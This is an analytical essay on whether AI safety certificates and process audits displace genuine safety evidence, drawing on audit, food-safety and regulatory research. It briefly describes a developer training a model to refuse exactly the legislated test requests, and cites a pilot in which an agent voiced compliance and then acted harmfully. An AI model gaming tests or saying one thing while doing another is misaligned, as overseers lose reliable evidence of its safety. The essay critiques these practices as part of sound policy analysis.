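A certificate displaces safety evidence if it leaves that evidence worse than it would have been without the certificate. Showing that a certificate reveals little about safety isn't enough to establish this. If the developer that sent its model 3,000 harmful requests gets a certificate and goes on testing as hard as before, the certificate hasn't displaced any evidence.

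### Rules that nobody follows and rules that don't work

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, plans and procedures because outsiders expect them. A hospital without a safety committee looks irresponsible, whether or not a committee would make its patients safer. Following all of these procedures could get in the way of daily work, so organisations separate their formal structure from what staff actually do, which sociologists call decoupling, and avoid inspections that would reveal the difference.

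Decoupling need not be dishonest. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordinating across the company, some gaps between policy and practice were deliberate and others arose unintentionally.

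Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that this familiar gap between policy and practice obscures a more common and more important gap between means and ends. In a means–ends gap, people follow the rules but the rules don't achieve their purpose. The table shows how both gaps would appear in the 3,000-request test.

| What the developer did | Followed the rules? | Could the test find harmful answers? | Result of a process check |
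|---|---|---|---|
| Sent all 3,000 requests and used an accurate grader | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Sent 2,500 requests and reported 3,000 | No | Yes | Fail |
| Sent all 3,000 and used a grader that counts apologies as refusals | Yes | No | Pass |
| Sent 2,500, reported 3,000 and used that same grader | No | No | Fail, then a pass once the developer sends the other 500 |

A process check catches the missing requests but not the useless grader, unless the protocol also requires a competent check of the grader.

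Bromley and Powell expected means–ends gaps to have three main consequences: internal structures become more complex, organisations keep reforming themselves, and they often divert resources from their core goals. The third is the general form of the argument that process assurance displaces safety evidence.

Closing one gap may even widen the other. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) considers fields where outsiders struggle to observe what companies do, trace its effects and measure the results. Standard-setters in these fields tend to respond to cheating with concrete, uniform rules and strong incentives to obey them. Such rules make compliance easier to enforce, but they suit complicated problems badly and discourage people from using their judgement.

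For example, a regulator worried about skipped tests could write the 3,000 requests into law. Any inspector could then confirm that a developer had used them, but the developer could train its model to refuse exactly those requests. Wijen makes a theoretical argument, illustrated with environmental and social standards, and does not measure how often the trade-off occurs.

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) applied similar ideas to auditing. From the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Auditors can't watch all the work of a hospital or a university, so they examine its internal controls instead, and the organisation learns to produce controls that auditors can examine. In his subtitle, Power calls such audits "rituals of verification" because they reassure people even when nobody knows how much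 they would detect. He thought an organisation might respond by keeping the audit separate from its real work, or by letting the audit reshape that work. Only the second response would directly displace other efforts.

Power's phrases "audit society" and "audit explosion" spread far beyond accounting, as even his critic Maltby acknowledges in *There is no such thing as audit society*, but their popularity doesn't show how often audits turn into rituals. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power answered critics with a model of how the audit trail itself shapes an organisation. For instance, an AI tester who must record every step might prefer a scripted test to improvised attacks because the script is easier to document.

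### Whether a process is cheaper to check

American food inspection shows that it can be much easier to check whether a company follows its plan than whether the plan is good. In the late 1990s the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to use a system called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). Each plant had to work out where its food might become contaminated, set limits at those points, monitor them and keep records.

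The department had inspectors in the plants continuously, but according to *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), they could judge only whether a plant carried out its plan, not how well the plant had designed it. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all the plans in their areas. When the department examined 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete. The 47 plants were less than 1% of the total, so the exact share may differ at other plants, but a plant could clearly follow its plan every day and never control a hazard that the plan left out.

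Checks of a process can also take little time and expertise because they are shallow. The Food and Drug Administration visited each fish processor only once a year. On about half of those visits, the production line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running, and the inspectors could only read the paperwork. For AI, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit covers whether management processes exist, but not whether staff understand the systems they manage. An auditor who questioned engineers about their model would learn more but need more time and expertise.

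Testing a model can cost much less than auditing a company, which is the best reply to the premise that process evidence is cheaper than safety evidence. A developer can send 3,000 requests in minutes, while a certification audit takes people days or weeks. Some of the most useful tests, such as trying to open an outside website from a supposedly isolated system, take seconds. The premise is therefore wrong about individual tests, but it holds for conclusive results, because a company can buy a complete audit of its procedures today and cannot yet buy, at any price, a conclusive finding that a general-purpose model is safe.

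### Who rewards the certificate

For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance and related work, who named regulation and market forces as major reasons for the industry to develop. The report recommends showing clients how assurance helps with business needs such as revenue. This is a sensible way to win customers, but a developer that buys assurance to increase sales has little reason to pay for a test that might reduce them. Some interviewees also felt that standards limit what an assessor does in practice.

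European law offers a further reward, the presumption of conformity. Companies might also hope to use test records in court. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) found in a small pilot evaluation that an agent can produce compliant language and then take a harmful action. The paper warns that a company could cite the agent's written refusals as evidence of due diligence. The pilot didn't examine whether a judge would accept this defence.

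Respondents to a US government consultation raised similar concerns. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) reports warnings about checklist compliance and "audit-washing", a term Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu coined for using weak audit criteria to misrepresent an AI system. The AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, complained that certifications generally show only whether developers followed the guidelines they had promised to follow, which they or their industry typically wrote. NTIA still recommended mandatory audits for high-risk systems, and said all audits should at least be able to validate claims about performance, limitations and governance.

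Lawmakers can change these rewards. The EU's code for general-purpose models, for example, addresses the quality of evaluations without granting that presumption. Buyers also have their own reasons to want more than a certificate. A bank that loses money whenever its AI loan adviser makes a mistake should want to see error rates. But it has much less incentive to seek evidence about harms to strangers, such as somebody using the same model to plan a fraud against another bank's customers. The premise is most plausible for harms that neither the developer nor its customer has to pay for.

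### What readers think a certificate means

Accountants have studied a similar misunderstanding for about fifty years. In 1974 Carl Liggio, a lawyer at an accounting firm, coined the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what auditors and users of accounts expect an audit to achieve. Part of the gap comes from poor work by auditors or weak auditing standards, and the rest comes from users who expect more than any auditor could deliver.

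*Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), by the international accountancy body ACCA, surveyed 11,000 members of the public in 11 countries. Only 34% correctly identified what an auditor does, which is to give an opinion on whether a company's accounts present a true and fair view. That figure exaggerates the confusion, because the wrong options included near misses, such as verifying that the accounts contain no material mistakes. A better sign of misunderstanding is that 55% agreed that companies wouldn't fail if auditors did their jobs properly, since a company with accurate accounts can still fail because nobody wants its products.

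Quick, in *The audit expectation gap* (2020), reviewed 88 articles based on surveys. Several of the common mistakes have close equivalents for the 3,000 requests:

| What readers believe about a financial audit | What the auditor does | Equivalent mistake about the AI test |
|---|---|---|
| A clean opinion guarantees financial health | Gives an opinion on the accounts | A verified test means a safe model |
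| The auditor is certain | Gets reasonable assurance | The model never gives harmful answers |
| The auditor examines everything | Often works from samples | The test covered every kind of harm |
| The auditor's main job is to find fraud | Looks for material misstatements, while managers have the main responsibility for preventing fraud | The firm looked for dangers that the developer had missed |

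Some direct evidence about AI comes from *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, for which Scharowski et al. (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Labels increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. But the interviews suggested that labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more than worries about how well a model performs. Other experiments on AI trust seals have had mixed results.

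Hospitals and regulators are a more important audience than the public, and they employ specialists who can check a certificate's scope. A British survey described by Quick found that fund managers knew about the expectation gap, although someone who knows that people misread audits can still misread one. Misunderstanding is therefore likely among the general public and possible among busy executives, but nobody has shown that it is common among the people who approve or regulate AI models.

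Certifiers shouldn't use this uncertainty as an excuse. ACCA acknowledges that some accountants may have blamed public ignorance to resist change, and argues that readers' mistakes don't invalidate their demands for better audits. Someone who wrongly believes that a firm checked a model for weapons risks may still be right to want that check.

### Whether effort moves

Process assurance can displace safety evidence only if both use the same scarce resource. If a small company that sells hiring software has one engineer with 400 hours available before a release, and preparing for certification takes 150 of them, only 250 remain for bias tests. At a leading AI developer, the people who prepare for certification and the biologists who test for weapons risks are different people, and the developer can usually afford to hire more of both. The scarce resources there are time before release and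 senior managers' attention. A board with an hour to discuss a new model might spend 50 minutes on its audit findings and ten on what the tests could have missed.

Outsiders may also change what they scrutinize, even if the developer changes nothing. A buyer who used to ask for test results might accept the certificate instead, and a journalist might stop asking about the grader.

The evidence that this has happened in AI is weak. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) asserts that organisations have invested heavily in governance documents and built almost nothing to enforce them, but it measures neither kind of spending. It also cites a report in which 68% of organisations that had suffered data breaches had no AI governance policy. The report tracked six governance controls from 2025 to 2026, and five became less common. Organisations with breaches may be worse run than most, but these figures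 suggest general neglect of governance rather than too much paperwork.

Research on AI ethics mostly concerns the gap between policy and practice. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) notes that organisations increasingly agree on principles such as fairness and safety but struggle to apply them, and that internal audits seem to be rarer than other ethical practices because they are harder to carry out. If so, many companies have too few process checks for those checks to displace safety evidence.

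A process requirement can also produce work that wouldn't otherwise happen. A Massachusetts law required companies to plan how they might use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans. About 80% of the facilities in one survey, cited by Coglianese and Lazer, reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. The state's companies cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41% between 1990 and 1999. The law can't account for the whole reduction, because many other New England states without such a programme also saw unusually large falls in toxic emissions.

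Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to explain when a planning requirement works. C is the cost of looking for a problem, M is the company's gain or loss from acting on what it finds, and E(M) is the gain it expects before it looks. Without regulation, the company looks if E(M) is greater than C, and acts if M turns out to be positive. In their example, a company has a 10% chance of finding a way to save $1 million and otherwise saves nothing. E(M) is $100,000, so it looks only if looking costs less than that. The last column of the table applies the model to AI.

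| Does looking pay the company? | Does acting pay the company? | What a regulator has to enforce | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | A fault that drives customers away |
| No | Yes | Looking | A rare error that is expensive to find but cheap to fix |
| Yes | No | Acting | A routine quality test that also reveals help with fraud, which is expensive to stop |
| No | No | Both | A weapons test that could delay a profitable release |

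If a regulator enforces only the duty to act on serious dangers a developer finds, such as by delaying a model, the developer has a reason to search less thoroughly. Requiring the search as well reduces this incentive, but the developer can still comply with a search too weak to find anything. Process requirements should therefore add to safety evidence when someone competent judges the quality of the search, and are most likely to displace it when nobody does.

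### The case for regulating management

Coglianese and Lazer defend process rules with an argument that fits AI well. A regulator can require particular equipment or actions, set limits on results, or make a company plan how to control its own risks. They call the last approach management-based regulation. Requiring equipment or actions works best when companies are alike and their technology is stable, and limiting results works best when the regulator can measure them cheaply. Management-based regulation makes most sense when neither set of conditions holds.

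Food plants differ too much for one set of instructions to suit them all, and laboratory results may arrive after perishable food has left the plant. The company also knows its machinery and staff better than a visiting inspector does, so it can spot risks the inspector would miss. AI models change faster than food plants, and people use a single model for thousands of purposes. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue on these grounds that fixed rules can't keep up with AI and that the law should instead require companies to supervise their systems continually.

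Coglianese and Crum discuss a self-driving car that hit and killed a pedestrian on a dark road in Arizona in 2018. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more night-time testing. If so, checking the process would have led to more safety evidence.

Results in other fields are encouraging. After HACCP began, the Department of Agriculture found Salmonella in 10–60% fewer samples, depending on the type of meat. Reported illness from seven kinds of foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that such comparisons don't account for other possible causes. Coglianese and Crum cite later research that links HACCP to reductions in foodborne illness and links state planning laws to reductions in toxic air pollution.

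Even when plans are poor, process checks can also expose invented results and honest mistakes, and they preserve records that investigators may need years later, such as the implant maker PIP's purchasing records and Anthropic's transcripts.

The science of AI evaluation is also immature. If regulators refused to check processes until that changed, the public would have to rely on developers' own word, because there is no good safety evidence to use instead. This is the strongest part of the defence. It justifies using process assurance alongside whatever safety evidence exists, but not giving up the search for better evidence.

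Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that when a regulator can't measure results, it may also be unable to tell what good management is, and companies may "simply go through the motions". In food safety, the department tested meat for Salmonella and E. coli alongside its process rules, so it had some way of knowing whether the plans worked. The problem is especially serious for AI. Developers could count common failures in much the same way, but they can't count catastrophes that haven't happened, so management rules are most needed for the risks where it is hardest to tell whether the rules work.

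Even supporters of management-based strategies don't want to rely on them alone. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash write that the benefits are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make these strategies the "mainstay" of environmental protection. Coglianese and Crum write that good results are never guaranteed and that companies must keep updating their plans, and they would still expect an AI-assisted braking system to pass the same performance tests as any other brakes.

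### Remedies compared

Five reforms could make displacement less likely. They deal with different parts of the problem, so a regulator may need several of them.

| Remedy | What it could improve | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of what nobody examined | Readers' understanding | People don't read it, or misread it |
| Expiry when the model changes | Reliance on out-of-date findings | The developer renews the certificate with the same weak test |
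| Auditors who choose their own tests | The gap between following rules and finding danger | Too few auditors have the skill or access |
| Payment that the developer doesn't control | Auditors' honesty | An honest auditor follows a weak protocol |
| Liability for harm | The developer's reasons to look for danger | Victims can't trace the harm, or the developer can't pay for it |

The easiest remedy is to state what nobody examined. The firm that checked the 3,000 requests could add one line: "We did not assess whether the grader recognises harmful answers." Research on financial audits gives only limited reason to expect that this would prevent misunderstanding. According to Quick, surveys suggest that longer audit reports might narrow the expectation gap but could also create new misunderstandings, and experiments cast doubt on whether longer reports help at all. Teaching people about audits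 reduces the gap but does not close it. The added line would still be useful to expert buyers, and a developer would find it harder to claim that the firm had checked more than it did.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings expire automatically, which would stop a developer from using an old result to sell a newer model. But if every change requires a new audit, a developer may delay an urgent safety fix to keep its certificate. A rule could allow such fixes immediately and require new tests within a few weeks. Expiry makes findings more current, but it doesn't make the underlying test better at detecting danger.

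Letting auditors choose their own tests is the most direct remedy for rules that don't work. A developer can't train its model on requests it has never seen, and an auditor who distrusts the grader can use a different one. The Department of Agriculture similarly took its own samples of meat. Results would be harder to compare if every auditor used different tests, so a regulator could require some common tests and let auditors choose the rest. The larger obstacle is the shortage of qualified testers with enough access.

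Independent payment has the best experimental support, from the pollution audits in Gujarat, although that experiment also changed other things. Coglianese and Lazer also expect private certifiers to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors because they want to please their clients. But even an honest auditor will report a misleading count if their only job is to count the 3,000 refusals.

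Liability gives a developer a reason to look for dangers that no protocol mentions, because the developer would have to pay for the harm even if it had followed every procedure. Coglianese and Lazer note that people often can't trace contaminated food to a particular plant, which weakens the plant's reasons to be careful. A fraud victim may likewise never learn which model wrote the scam message, and a catastrophe could cause more damage than any company could pay for. Liability can also discourage record-keeping, since a frank internal audit may later help the other side in court. The US government tried to reassure companies that it generally wouldn't use their environmental audits against them.

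Liability could even cause process assurance to displace more safety evidence if courts treated a certificate as proof that the developer had been careful. A better rule would let the developer present the certificate as evidence of care, but let the victim argue that a competent developer would have known the test was weak.

The most promising approach is to let auditors choose their own tests and have someone independent of the developer pay them. Changing only who pays would mainly make auditors report honestly on tests that may be poor. An auditor who can choose the tests but depends on the developer for fees has a reason to choose easy ones.

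### What would show displacement in AI

No published study appears to have measured whether process assurance displaces safety evidence in AI. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* reviews work on both kinds of decoupling and provides the concepts researchers need, but they would have to apply them to AI developers. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues that research on corporate responsibility must move from studying whether companies carry out responsibility activities to studying how those activities affect society and the environment. For AI, this would mean measuring how well developers' tests detect danger as well as counting their certificates.

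A researcher could look for displacement by comparing hiring-software companies before and after some of them get certified. Suppose average testing time per release rises from 400 to 440 hours at the certified companies and from 400 to 600 at similar uncertified ones. Testing at the certified companies has grown, but by 160 hours less than at the uncertified ones, which would suggest that certification displaced some testing. If it had risen to 700 hours instead, certification would seem to have encouraged testing.

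Companies that seek certificates may differ from the rest in other ways, so it would be better to offer free certification to a random half of those that want it. Hours are also a poor measure of quality. The researcher could give every company a copy of its own software with a hidden bias and record how many find it. The evidence for displacement would be strongest if the certified companies kept better records but found the bias less often.

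Buyers would be easier to study. A researcher could show 400 procurement specialists the same AI product, give a random half of them a management-system certificate as well, and count how many in each group ask for test results. If 60% asked without the certificate and 45% asked with it, the difference would be about three times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance. This would show that the certificate made buyers less likely to ask for test results, even if the developer was testing as much as before.

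There are too few leading AI developers for statistical comparisons of this kind, so outsiders would need to follow each one closely. Warning signs would include experts spending less time attacking each new model while audit spending grows, system cards that cite certificates in place of test results, and boards that approve releases without asking what the tests could have missed. Several of these signs are visible only inside the company. Evaluators with employee-like access could record them now, before Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028, to give researchers a baseline.
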